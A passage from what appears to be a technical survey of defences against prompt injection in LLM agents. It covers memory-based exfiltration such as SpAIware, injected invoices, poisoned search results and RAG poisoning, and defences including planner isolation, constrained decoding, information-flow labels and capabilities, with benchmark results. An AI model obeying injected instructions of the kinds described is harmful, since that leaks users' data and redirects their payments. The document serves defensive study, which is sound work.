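### Memory between requests

An agent that remembers earlier work can store an attack for later. SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT described in 2024, began when a user asked about a malicious page or document. An instruction in that text made ChatGPT save a second instruction to its long-term memory, which the application loaded into every later conversation. From then on, ChatGPT's answers included an image whose web address contained the user's messages, so displaying the image sent those messages to the attacker.

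Starting a fresh conversation does not remove the instruction, because the application reloads the memory. Dongol models a defence that withdraws the image tool when the agent reads a web page and restores it at the start of each new session. The defence fails because loading the memory leaves the image tool available, even though an attacker may have written that memory. Dongol proves that if loading the memory also withdraws the image tool and the tool for saving memories, the stored instruction can no longer leak anything through them.

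Untrusted text can still steer an isolated planner if the planner reads that text from memory. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of an agent that retrieves an invoice on Monday and saves its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a malicious instruction. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed yesterday. If the application shows the planner the saved invoice, the instruction can change Tuesday's plan. If the application hides the invoice from the planner, a correct plan may still send the money to the attacker's account.

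### SPA

SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, calls the planner once for each request. The planner writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieving a saved result, calling a tool, querying the quarantined model, showing something to the user, branching and looping. Ordinary code checks the plan before any tool runs. If a check fails, SPA abandons the request rather than calling the planner again, so an attacker cannot use repeated rejections to steer the planner towards a different plan.

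SPA stores each result in memory in three parts: a description, the result itself, and its label. The planner can see only the description, which gives the result's format, what it represents, why an earlier plan asked for it, and which request produced it. The planner itself wrote the notes on what the result represents and why it was requested before the tool ran, so they contain nothing from the result. On Tuesday the planner can see that an invoice exists and write a step to retrieve it, but the account number appears only when the plan runs. It arrives with its original label, so a policy can still block the payment.

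SPA also has an optional abstract mode for untrusted tool descriptions. A model reads only the user's request and invents descriptions of the tools the task would need. The planner writes its plan with these imaginary tools, and a later stage matches each one to an installed tool. If that stage finds no match for a tool in the plan, SPA stops. The idea comes from ACE, an earlier system.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4-nano. They also split each of the 97 user tasks into two to five requests, so that later requests depended on saved results.

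| Version of SPA | Utility, single requests | Attack success rate, single requests | Utility, linked requests | Attack success rate, linked requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool descriptions, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Real tool descriptions, label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Abstract mode, no label checks | 14.1% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| Abstract mode, label checks | 6.7% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
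| Real tool descriptions, no label checks, saved results shown to the planner | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.6% |

The planner performed well without seeing its saved results. With real tool descriptions and no label checks, it retrieved the right result in 95.4% of the cases where an earlier request had stored it, and hiding the contents lowered utility by only 3.4 percentage points. The security benefit is harder to judge. Showing the contents raised the attack success rate from 0.3% to 0.6%, but Girrens and Wang say the attack they used is a weak test of instructions that lie dormant in memory. SpAIware is better evidence that such instructions are a real danger.

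The zeros for abstract mode are weak evidence that it is secure. On single requests, about three quarters of the runs ended because SPA could not match an imaginary tool to a real one, which made those runs hard to attack. The attacks were also planted in tool results, so they did not test whether abstract mode stops attacks in tool descriptions, as it is meant to. Until the matching improves, a designer who needs a working agent would do better to install only tools whose descriptions someone trustworthy has written or checked.

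## Limiting what the quarantined model can report back

An isolated planner can still decide whether to book a meeting if the quarantined model sends it a short answer about the emails. To keep an attacker's instruction out of that answer, the designer can limit the replies to a fixed set, such as "yes" and "no", and use software to prevent any other reply.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding forces a model's output to fit a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the fields an answer must contain and the kind of value each field can hold. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software normally samples the next token according to those scores. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe how constrained decoding changes this loop:

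1. The software works out, from the schema and the output so far, which tokens could come next.
2. The model scores every token as usual.
3. The software masks the tokens that the schema rules out, which reduces their probability to zero.
4. The software samples one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the output and starts again, until it samples the token that ends the answer.

*Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) gives a JSON example in which the only valid tokens after an opening brace are a quotation mark, which starts a field name, and a closing brace, which ends an empty object. Similarly, if the schema allows only "true" or "false", the mask removes the word "forward" even if an injected instruction gives it the highest score.

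This works only if the software enforces the whole schema. Geng and colleagues tested four open-source tools on the official test suite for JSON schemas, which covers 45 categories of features. XGrammar let through output that broke the schema in 38 categories, while Guidance did so in one. Commercial services support fewer features. Amazon's AWS does not support minimum or maximum values for numbers in its structured outputs. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* also lists limits on numbers and text length as unsupported. A helper function described in Anthropic's *Structured outputs* moves unsupported limits into the field descriptions, where they are only text for the model to read. Ordinary code therefore has to check ranges and lengths after the model answers and reject anything outside the limits.

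An answer in the right form can still be wrong, even without an attacker. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. With constrained decoding, every output fit its schema; without it, the rate for two of the models was only 78.6%. But when one task required a web search and an email, the smallest model requested only the search, and its output still fit the schema, which required only one call.

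### Types ordered by capacity

In FIDES, Costa and colleagues order types of answer by how much information they can carry:

yes/no ⊑ fixed list ⊑ free text

The symbol ⊑ means that the type on the left can carry no more information than the type on the right. The planner sends the quarantined model a question and a schema for the answer. The system stores the answer in a new variable, with a label that records its type and how far the system can trust it. A policy can then allow a consequential action after the planner has read an untrusted yes or no, but block the same action after it has read untrusted free text. Costa and colleagues claim that a yes/no answer limits the influence of untrusted information to one bit.

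In the meeting task, if the quarantined model answers yes, the planner has it extract the date, time and participants into a second variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it. The one-bit limit applies to the decision to create an event but not to the event's details, so an attacker who writes the request also chooses the time and participants.

Costa and colleagues also suggest letting the quarantined model choose from a list of tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. A stranger's email could then trigger a forward, so the list should contain only actions that strangers are allowed to trigger.

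Letting the planner read even a yes/no answer weakens the guarantee from isolation. Foerster and colleagues state that guarantee only for systems in which the quarantined model controls no part of the control flow. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their planner technically breaks the strict rule that every tool call must come from trusted inputs. They accept this because they consider a yes or no alone unlikely to carry an injection. That is plausible, but their experiments do not test it because they omitted constrained decoding, which they considered unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. Garby and colleagues argue that a reviewer should scrutinise this kind of deliberate exception.

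### Counting the bits

For an answer with N possible values, the limit of log₂ N bits gives these figures:

| What the planner receives | Possible values | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no answer | 2 | 1 |
| One yes/no answer, or notice that the model failed to answer | 3 | 1.6 |
| One choice from a list of 8 | 8 | 3 |
| A whole-number score from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 |
| Forty yes/no answers | 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion | 40 |
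| Only the number of yeses among forty answers | 41 | 5.4 |
| A whole number of up to 300 digits | 10³⁰⁰ | 997 |

If everything else stays the same, including the user's request, the trusted data and any random choices in the planner's output, the planner behaves differently only when it receives different answers from the quarantined model. If those answers contain b bits in total, there are at most 2ᵇ possible sets of answers, so an attacker can steer the planner to at most 2ᵇ different behaviours. One yes/no answer allows at most two behaviours, and one choice from a list of eight allows at most eight. A designer can examine every behaviour before releasing the agent when there are this few, but not when there are a trillion.

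The designer can often reduce the total without losing anything the task needs. If the planner only needs to know whether any of forty emails requests a meeting, ordinary code can combine the yes/no answers for each email into one bit. Writing the plan in advance also helps. In Girrens and Wang's SPA, a plan with a single branch has only two possible sequences of actions, however many bits decide which one runs.

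FIDES's labels do not track this total. Combining two yes/no labels gives another yes/no label, so the label is the same after forty questions as after one, although the planner has received up to 40 bits. A designer who wants a limit in bits must also limit the number of questions and count anything else the planner can observe, such as error messages or response times.

The logarithm gives the maximum influence, and the real influence may be smaller. Quantitative information flow is the study of how much an observation reduces uncertainty about a secret. *GIF* (2026) applies it to language models by measuring how much a model's output reveals about small changes to its internal representation of a piece of input. This can help find the passages that most affect an answer. But an attacker can rewrite a whole email, so the maximum is the safer figure for a guarantee.

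### What a single bit can trigger

A single bit can be enough to approve a payment, so a designer has to consider both how many bits the quarantined model can report back and the worst action each value can trigger.

| Question for the quarantined model | Maximum bits | Worst result of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which of eight folders does this email belong in? | 3 | The email goes into the wrong folder |
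| Does any email request a meeting? | 1 | The agent books an unwanted meeting or misses a real one |
| Should the agent pay this invoice? | 1 | The agent pays a false invoice |

The folder question gives an attacker control over more bits than the invoice question, but far less power. The invoice answer can't be made any smaller, so the designer has to limit the payment it can trigger. In Dongol's payment example, the checking software allows payments only to the user's known billers. A false "yes" can still pay one of those billers money the user does not owe, and a cap on the amount would reduce that loss.

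The user could also approve each payment. Dongol shows that approving one use of a tool is not enough, because an injection can use up the approval before the planned call runs. The approval has to cover the exact call, including the payee and the amount.

Attackers can change fixed-choice answers quite often. In *S1-EC*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied fast models that choose from a list of options without writing text. Developers use these models to route requests and authorise actions. The researchers added misleading text to the part of the input an outsider could write, which turned correct decisions into wrong ones in 72% of cases, averaged over four benchmarks. On one set of yes/no questions, accuracy fell from 81% to zero. In another test, such a model had to allow, block or escalate actions proposed by a second model. The attack changed 45% of its decisions, and 17% of the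 attempts led to a violation.

The same attack changed only 4% and 2% of decisions on two benchmarks when the target was Qwen-3.8-flash, a model that generates text in the usual way. This is a reason to prefer an ordinary language model as the quarantined model, but not a strong one, because Wang and colleagues designed the attack for the fast models, and an attack designed for Qwen might work much better.

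### Type-directed privilege separation

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest test of restricted answers. In its design, the quarantined model can send the planner only four types of value: whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes/no values, and choices from a list that the developer has checked. It can send several values in a bundle called a handoff. The developer limits the length of any list in the handoff, since an attacker might otherwise encode text in a long series of permitted values. The planner can send information to the quarantined model without these restrictions.

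Jacob and colleagues applied this design to three agents whose planners need to know something about untrusted text.

The shopping agent searches a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products for one that meets the user's request. The quarantined model reads product reviews written by strangers and gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The planner sees the median of each score and the number of reviews. In the attack, one review of the right product contained an instruction meant to steer the agent away from that product.

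The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. The quarantined model reads the other person's replies and returns a list of suggested times, each chosen from fixed one-hour slots. There are nine slots a day for seven days, so each choice carries just under 6 bits of information. A separate model, which never sees the other person's emails, writes the agent's replies. In the attack, the other person tried to get the private event descriptions in the user's calendar.

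The bug-fixing agent repairs software after reading a bug report that anyone could have written. The quarantined model returns one of 52 bug categories, one of three sizes of repair, and a list of suspicious places in the code. It describes each place with a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as "region suspected to contain the bug". Unlike quarantined models in the basic pattern, this one can run commands, but only in its own copy of the code. The planner starts from a clean copy. In the attack, the bug report included an instruction to create an unrelated file.

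| Agent | Model | Utility, undefended | Utility, defended | Attack success rate, undefended | Attack success rate, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The calendar result is the most encouraging, because a list of times contains nearly everything the agent needs from the emails. The shopping result is weaker evidence of what the agent loses when scores replace reviews. The simulated shop had no reviews, so Jacob and colleagues generated them with GPT-4o, and purchases are graded on whether the product matches the request, not on whether its reviews are good.

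The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successful repairs. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the explanations in real bug reports, which often matter to the repair but do not fit into categories and line numbers. Finding a workable schema also took a lot of testing on a separate set of bugs.

The three zeros come from one fixed injection per agent, so they confirm that the software works as designed but would be weak evidence of security on their own. The main argument for security is that none of the permitted values can express a command. For whole numbers, this holds only if their range is checked, because a number with hundreds of digits could encode a sentence. A planner probably wouldn't decode it, but a range check rules out the possibility.

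The bug-fixing handoff is safe because of its form, not its size. Suppose the code has 4,096 files, none longer than 1,024 lines. Each suspicious place then carries up to 12 bits for the file, 10 for each of two line numbers and 3 for the role, or 35 in total. Five places, together with the bug category and the size of the repair, carry about 182 bits, which allows too many possible reports (about 2¹⁸²) to usefully limit the agent's behaviour. The attacker cannot tell the agent to create a file, but can direct it to almost any part of the code and describe a fault that does not exist. Jacob and colleagues exclude such misinformation from their definition of prompt injection but acknowledge that it can still make the agent less useful. Anyone running the agent would still need to test and review its repairs.

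### Tasks that need free text

Some tasks that seem to need free text need only a few facts from it. An agent that pays bills can have the quarantined model choose the payee from the user's list of billers and return the amount as a number within a set range. If the payee is not on the list, the agent can stop and ask the user.

When a person or a tool needs the text but the planner does not, the planner can pass it on without reading it. Jacob and colleagues' calendar agent, for example, uses a hidden variable to put the meeting description into the calendar entry. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes software with two output channels, so when the agent prints protected text, the user's terminal shows the full text but the agent receives only a placeholder. The software is designed to keep secrets from a model in the cloud, but the same arrangement would keep an attacker's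 text from a planner. This arrangement does not protect the user from a false summary.

A third method is to have the trusted model write several versions of the text and the quarantined model choose one. In the bug-fixing agent, a planning model that sees only the handoff and a clean copy of the code writes three repair plans in ordinary English. A quarantined judge reads the original bug report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one. That choice carries at most 1.6 bits, although the plan may be several paragraphs long. The method works only if one of the plans is good, and the trusted model has to write them without reading the bug report.

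Sometimes the planner has to read the text itself, such as when a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a document. No schema can then limit what the attacker might convey, so the designer must either block consequential actions or have the user approve each exact call.

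## Labelling data and checking every action

When the planner has to read untrusted text, software outside the model can still block the resulting actions. To do this, it needs a record of which data could have influenced each action and who may see the data that the action sends out. Information-flow control keeps this record in labels, which ordinary code attaches to data and checks before every tool call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what influenced an agent, places this approach in a tradition that goes back to Denning's work in 1976.

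### Labels and how they combine

A trust label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A reader label lists the people who may see a piece of data. When a program or a model combines several pieces of data, the software works out the label of the result with an operation called a join, written ⊔. Anything derived even partly from untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result:

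T ⊔ U = U

{Ana, Ben, Carl} ⊔ {Ben, Carl, Dev} = {Ben, Carl}

A join can make data less trusted or remove readers, but never the opposite. Labels therefore have an order, written ⊑, in which T ⊑ U and a shorter list of readers ranks above a longer list that contains it. This order and join are part of the structure mathematicians call a lattice. Costa and colleagues pair the two labels, so each piece of data has a trust level and a list of readers. A designer who needs more detail than T and U can list everyone who may have written the data, and the join then merges the lists of writers.

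Each piece of data gets a label when it enters the system. The user's request and the system message start as trusted and public. A wrapper around each tool labels the tool's results, field by field if necessary, so an email's timestamp can be labelled trusted and its body untrusted.

Nobody can reliably tell from a model's output which parts of the input it used, so FIDES gives each output the join of the labels of everything in the prompt. In the basic agent loop, one untrusted email in the prompt makes every later tool request untrusted. When a tool runs, its result takes the join of the labels on the request, the arguments and any stored data the tool read.

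### Two policies

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies that the software can check before each call. The trusted-action policy allows a consequential action only if the request and all its arguments are trusted. The permitted-flow policy allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers.

Permitted flow alone limits what an injection can leak but does not stop the injection itself. Trusted action alone lets the agent send confidential data to an outsider, but only when no untrusted text influenced the request. The software treats such a release as intended by the user, even though a model can misread an honest request.

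Costa and colleagues assigned a rule to each of 27 tools for their tests on AgentDojo. For 21 of them, including payments, password changes and hotel bookings, the request must be trusted but the arguments need not be. Five tools that send or write data, including email, need to pass only one of the two checks, while the tool that adds people to a calendar event must pass both.

A check that ignores a payment's arguments leaves the payment open to data-flow attacks, such as an invoice that names the attacker's account. FIDES can also enforce a stricter rule that requires a trusted payee.

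### The email example with labels

Suppose the user again asks for the manager to be sent a summary of a project's emails. Ana, a colleague, has sent a progress report to the user and the manager. The attacker has emailed only the user, with an instruction to forward the newest message to an outside address. The software treats the body of every email as untrusted and lists the email's sender and recipients as the people allowed to read it.

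| Data | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Ana's email | Untrusted | User, Ana, manager |
| The attacker's email | Untrusted | User, attacker |
| Anything derived from both emails | Untrusted | User |

In the basic loop, the planner reads both emails, so everything it outputs afterwards has the label in the last row. If the emails stay hidden in variables, the planner's request keeps the label of the user's request, and only the message body has the label in the last row.

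| Requested call | Trusted action | Permitted flow |
|---|---|---|
| Basic loop: forward a message to the attacker | Fails | Fails, because only the user may read it |
| Basic loop: send the summary to the manager | Fails | Fails, because only the user may read it |
| Emails hidden: send the summary to the manager | Passes if the rule ignores the body's trust label | Fails, because the manager may not read the attacker's email |
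| Emails hidden: send a summary of Ana's email alone | Passes if the rule ignores the body's trust label | Passes |

In the basic loop, the checks block both the attack and the user's task. With the emails hidden, the summary is sent, because it passes one of the two checks and the rule that Costa and colleagues used for email requires only one. To guarantee that text reaches the manager only if the manager may read its source, a designer has to require permitted flow as well. A stranger could then block the summary by emailing the user about the project. The controller could prevent this by removing any email that the manager may not read before the quarantined model summarises the rest.

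### FIDES step by step

FIDES keeps track of a label for the planner's whole conversation, called the context label, and tries to avoid raising it.

1. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each field with the context label. It leaves a field visible if showing it would not raise the context label. Otherwise it stores the field in a variable, together with its label, and shows the planner only the variable's name.
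2. The planner requests its next call. Its context label has not changed, so the request is still trusted.
3. If the request contains variable names, FIDES replaces them with their contents. Each argument keeps its own label, so a policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message.
4. If the planner puts a question to the quarantined model, the answer's label combines the context label with the labels of everything that model read.
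5. If the planner opens a variable, the context takes on that variable's label. A policy can still allow the next action if the value has a restricted type, such as yes or no.

In one AgentDojo task, a user asks an agent to check the reviews of a Paris hotel and book it for four nights if its rating is above 4. FIDES hid the reviews and the rating from the planner. The planner had the quarantined model summarise them and determine whether the rating was above 4, then read only the answer about the rating, "true", and booked the hotel. Its reply to the user contained the name of the variable holding the summary, so the software could show the user the summary without giving it to the planner.

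### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested security with GPT-4o, using injections that named the tools the agent should call. With policy checks on, no attack succeeded against FIDES or even the basic loop, though some succeeded against both with the checks off.

The labels in this test were unusually favourable because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could arrive in a field wrongly labelled as trusted. They also corrected the benchmark's scoring by hand. AgentDojo had counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks on, and more against the other planners. In some of these cases the policy had blocked the call, and in others the agent had done something harmless that the policy allowed, such as creating a calendar event with no participants. Another attack made the agent praise a place in its answer to the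 user. This changed the output, but FIDES does not protect the answer's wording.

The table gives utility, in percent.

| Model and planner | Policy checks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic loop | Off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, basic loop | On | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | Off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | On | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
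| o1, basic loop | Off | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, basic loop | On | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES | Off | 77.5 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 79.0 |
| o1, FIDES | On | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

With checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic loop on average with GPT-4o, and 16 points more with o1. The whole defence lowered o1's average completion rate across the four settings from 84% in the basic loop without checks to 61% in FIDES with them. Travel is the only setting where the basic loop did better than FIDES with checks on, because many travel tasks use tools that need to pass only the permitted-flow check, and none of these tasks involves a forbidden release of data.

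### Capabilities

A label describes data. In a labelling system, the agent can request any call, and the software then checks the labels against a policy. A capability is an unforgeable permission to use a tool or a piece of data in a specified way, and a system built on capabilities lets the agent's program perform an action only if the program holds the permission for it.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* describes TACIT, in which an agent writes short programs in a restricted form of the language Scala 3. The type of each function shows which capabilities it might use, and the compiler checks the types before anything runs. A program might receive access to one folder within one block of code. The compiler rejects the program if it could keep that access after the block ends, for example inside a function that it returns.

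TACIT delivers confidential files in a sealed wrapper. A program can transform the contents only with a pure function, which holds no capabilities and so cannot write a file or contact a server. The result stays in the wrapper. The agent can have a trusted model summarise a confidential contract, but a program that tries to send the contract to a website will not compile. This works only if programs cannot forge capabilities or hide that they use them, so TACIT forbids features of Scala that bypass the type system. It also turns errors into ordinary values that the program can seal, because an error message might otherwise reveal a secret.

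In the email example, the designer could give the agent a capability to write only to the manager. The instruction to forward a message to an outsider would then fail, regardless of how the emails were labelled. But this capability does not record that part of the summary came from a stranger, and an injection can still misuse any permission the agent holds.

The TACIT experiments tested two models on a software project with a folder of secrets, with 131 trials per model. In 120 of each model's trials, text injected during an ordinary task was designed to extract the secrets. In the other 11, the user asked for them directly or under a pretext. With the wrapper, no secret reached the agent's output in any trial. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. In a version of AgentDojo adapted for TACIT, one injection succeeded.

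Agents remained about as useful when they wrote typed programs. On simulated customer service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of software repairs, MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

### Tracking labels through a program

CaMeL tracks data while its planner's program runs. In *Conflux*, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) describe its custom interpreter, which tracks what they call capabilities and enforces policies when the program calls a tool. These capabilities work more like labels than like the permissions in TACIT. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* classifies CaMeL as a system that tracks untrusted data at run time, and notes that such systems lose their tags once a value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. FIDES addresses this by labelling the whole conversation, and TACIT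 by keeping confidential text out of it.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) combines types with labels in a system called ELBA. The agent writes programs in Haskell, and an existing library keeps a label for everything the current program has read. Reading a web page raises that label, and the library then refuses any action whose policy requires more trusted data. A program can also hand the page to a second agent, which returns a sealed result without changing the first program's label. Unlike Willison's quarantined model, the second agent may call tools, but the library checks those calls against the label of what that agent has read.

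Zhou and colleagues ran ELBA and CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with four models: Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5. With policies off, ELBA completed 14 to 18 tasks and CaMeL 13 to 17, depending on the model. With policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 and CaMeL 4 to 6. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because it calls the model again as new data arrive.

Since these models resisted every standard attack even with policies off, Zhou and colleagues also simulated a model that always follows an injection. Whenever an agent received text containing one, the software deleted the agent's real task and left only the attacker's text. Between 16% and 42% of these attacks succeeded with policies off, but none of the 735 attempts on each model succeeded with policies on. This tests the checks more directly than the FIDES experiment does, because the result does not depend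 on whether a particular wording gets the model to follow the injection. However, the checks reduced the share of users' tasks that the agents completed under these attacks from 67–76% to 40–48%.

### When labels spread too far

Joins only ever make labels more restrictive, so a long task can end with everything untrusted or nobody allowed to read the result. This is called label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how far a better arrangement of agents could prevent it. Their simulation used no language model. It divided random tasks of up to 20 tool calls among several agents, marked some calls as sensitive, and let each agent keep the most restrictive label it had met. They measured the loss as

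L = (calls that introduce or run under a sensitive label) ÷ (all calls)

Direct links between agents kept L low because data did not have to pass through an intermediary and leave its label there. Using more agents also reduced L, since each has its own context, but in densely connected systems the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced L as well. For example, an email system could have one agent read the mailbox and another manage the calendar.

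Labels still spread even in the best arrangement, where agents communicated directly whenever the task required it and otherwise not at all. Gregory and colleagues conclude that someone has to remove labels at chosen points, through declassification or endorsement. Costa and colleagues mention one possible kind of endorsement, in which a document becomes trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it. But any attack the classifier misses would then be labelled trusted, so the guarantee would be no stronger than the classifier. Asking a person to approve the label change avoids this dependence but takes their time.

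### Finer tracking through models

Labels spread further than necessary, because a model's output often depends on only part of its input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. Costa and colleagues describe an earlier method that finds a smaller set of messages that leads to a similar response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. The new response needs only the labels of those messages, because the model did not read the others when generating it.

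Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, instead examine the model's attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information from one token to another. For a passage S in the input, Sightline measures

m(S) = Σ aₜᵢ, summed over every token i in S

where aₜᵢ is the share of attention that output position t pays to token i. It does this for every attention head (one of the many parallel attention units in a model). Xu and colleagues prove that if no chain of attention leads from a passage to the output, a very small change to the passage has no first-order effect on it.

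In practice, models attend at least slightly to all of their input. A model can attend strongly to a passage without using it, or weakly to one that determines the answer. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate that a passage was used. It then sets a threshold so that, on average, it misses no more than a chosen share of the passages the model used.

GIF, which measures an output's sensitivity to small changes in the input, can miss a passage that decides the answer. The measure includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the chosen token, so it is close to zero when the model is confident. For example, if an email leads a model to answer "yes" with 99.9% probability, GIF can still show almost no sensitivity to that email.

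Xu and colleagues tested Sightline on 120 steps from AgentDojo runs with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When set to miss at most 5% of real influences, it removed half of the unnecessary labels. All 34 calls that carried out an attack kept an untrusted label, so a policy like the one in FIDES would have blocked them. But the 5% limit depends on new inputs resembling those used to set the threshold, and an attacker can write text that does not. Until someone tests Sightline against adaptive attacks, a payment system would be safer with the cruder rule that labels everything.

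### Implicit flows and side channels

Untrusted or secret data can affect an action without appearing in it. For example, if a model sends a supplier a fixed sentence only when confidential emails report a delay, sending it reveals the delay. Checking the message alone would miss this.

In SPA, Girrens and Wang handle this by giving each step the labels of its arguments and of the conditions that led to it. The fixed sentence takes on the emails' label, and the permitted-flow check fails because the supplier isn't allowed to read the emails. The same rule makes a meeting request untrusted if the decision to create it depended on a stranger's email, so useful branches need an explicit exception.

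*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that looks for such influence after an agent has finished. It examines the log of a run, removes or replaces a suspicious piece of text, and assesses whether the agent would still have taken the same action. In one of the paper's examples, a poisoned search result contains an instruction to submit the agent's findings to an outside address before doing anything else. The instruction changes which tool the agent calls, even if none of the attacker's wording appears in the data the agent sends.

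On 400 test scenarios, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows from untrusted sources to sensitive actions, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Its combined score was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a baseline that Cai and colleagues call FIDES. The comparison seems unfair to the original FIDES system by Costa and colleagues. The baseline looks for known paths between labelled tools and misses the poisoned search result, but the original system's planner would either not see the result or become untrusted after reading it. NeuroTaint runs too late to block an action, so it is more useful for investigating an incident.

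Labels also miss signals outside the data they track. FIDES's guarantee excludes timing and the length of network messages. TACIT has a similar gap, since a program could reveal one bit by running longer when a secret has a certain value.

### Who writes the policies

Every system in this section needs someone to decide which sources are trusted and what each tool may do. *APPA* (2026) lets developers add this information gradually. Each tool can have a contract that states how trusted its inputs must be, who may receive its output and which actions must come first. The agent can still use unlabelled tools. If a check passes with some labels missing, it would also pass with a complete set of labels consistent with the existing ones.

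Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's Conflux uses an organisation's existing permissions instead of a separate policy language. It records everyone whose information influenced an action and allows the action only if all of them have permission to take it themselves. In their example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from Ben's report. The agent may do so only if both Ava and Ben have permission to update that record.

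This rule is easy to explain, but it blocks harmless work whenever a contributor lacks permission. The order of steps also matters, because an action that Ava could take before the agent reads Ben's report may be forbidden afterwards. The proof assumes that the system has recorded every influence on the model. On AgentDojo, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt tested only tasks that read data, so they did not measure how much useful work the rule would block.

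In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) write narrower policies that compare an action with specific records. When a user asks to buy the same shirt again, the policy requires the product number to match the shirt in the order history. An injected advertisement can lead the model to choose diet pills, but that purchase fails the check. The software checks the value itself, so it does not need to trace what influenced the model. The method suits product numbers, addresses and amounts, but it cannot check a written summary in the same way.

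When a call fails, the agent receives an explanation and the records it should have used, then tries again. Across four benchmarks, this reduced attack success rates from 30–74% to 0.2–14% and raised utility by up to 12.7%. Retries help with mistakes that no attacker caused, but they also give an attacker more attempts, a risk that SPA avoids. A language model drafted most of the policies from the users' requests, and Summers and colleagues checked the drafts by hand. They acknowledge that some policies may still not match the safety rule they were meant to enforce.

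## Bounding an answer written from several documents

Checks on an agent's actions cannot stop a forged email from causing the manager's summary to describe a late project as on time. The attacker doesn't need to hide an instruction in the email, because a believable false statement is enough.

Most research on this problem concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search tool called a retriever finds the documents most relevant to a question and puts them in the model's prompt. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called PoisonedRAG, which added five passages to the document collection for each target question. On Natural Questions, a standard set of search queries, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time. An ordinary RAG system puts all the retrieved passages in one prompt, so a poisoned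 passage can change how the model uses the others.

### One vote per document

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for limiting this influence, called isolate-then-aggregate. The model answers the question from each document separately, and a fixed rule combines the answers. A poisoned document can then change only the answer that came from it.

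If the answers come from a short list, such as "late" and "on time", the rule can be a majority vote. Suppose the winning answer has a votes and the runner-up has b. By replacing one document, an attacker can at most take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. After k replacements, the worst possible count is a − k to b + k. The winner is therefore safe if

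a − k > b + k, which is the same as a − b > 2k.

Suppose seven of ten emails count as votes for "late", two count as votes for "on time", and one doesn't mention the schedule. "Late" leads by 5 votes. Replacing two emails could reduce the vote to 5 to 4, which "late" still wins, but replacing three could make it 4 to 5.

An attacker who can only add documents may have less power. If the retriever always returns ten documents, each new one pushes out the lowest-ranked one, so the attacker can't choose which votes disappear. If the three lowest-ranked emails were the two "on time" votes and the one with no answer, three forged "on time" emails would leave "late" ahead 7 to 3.

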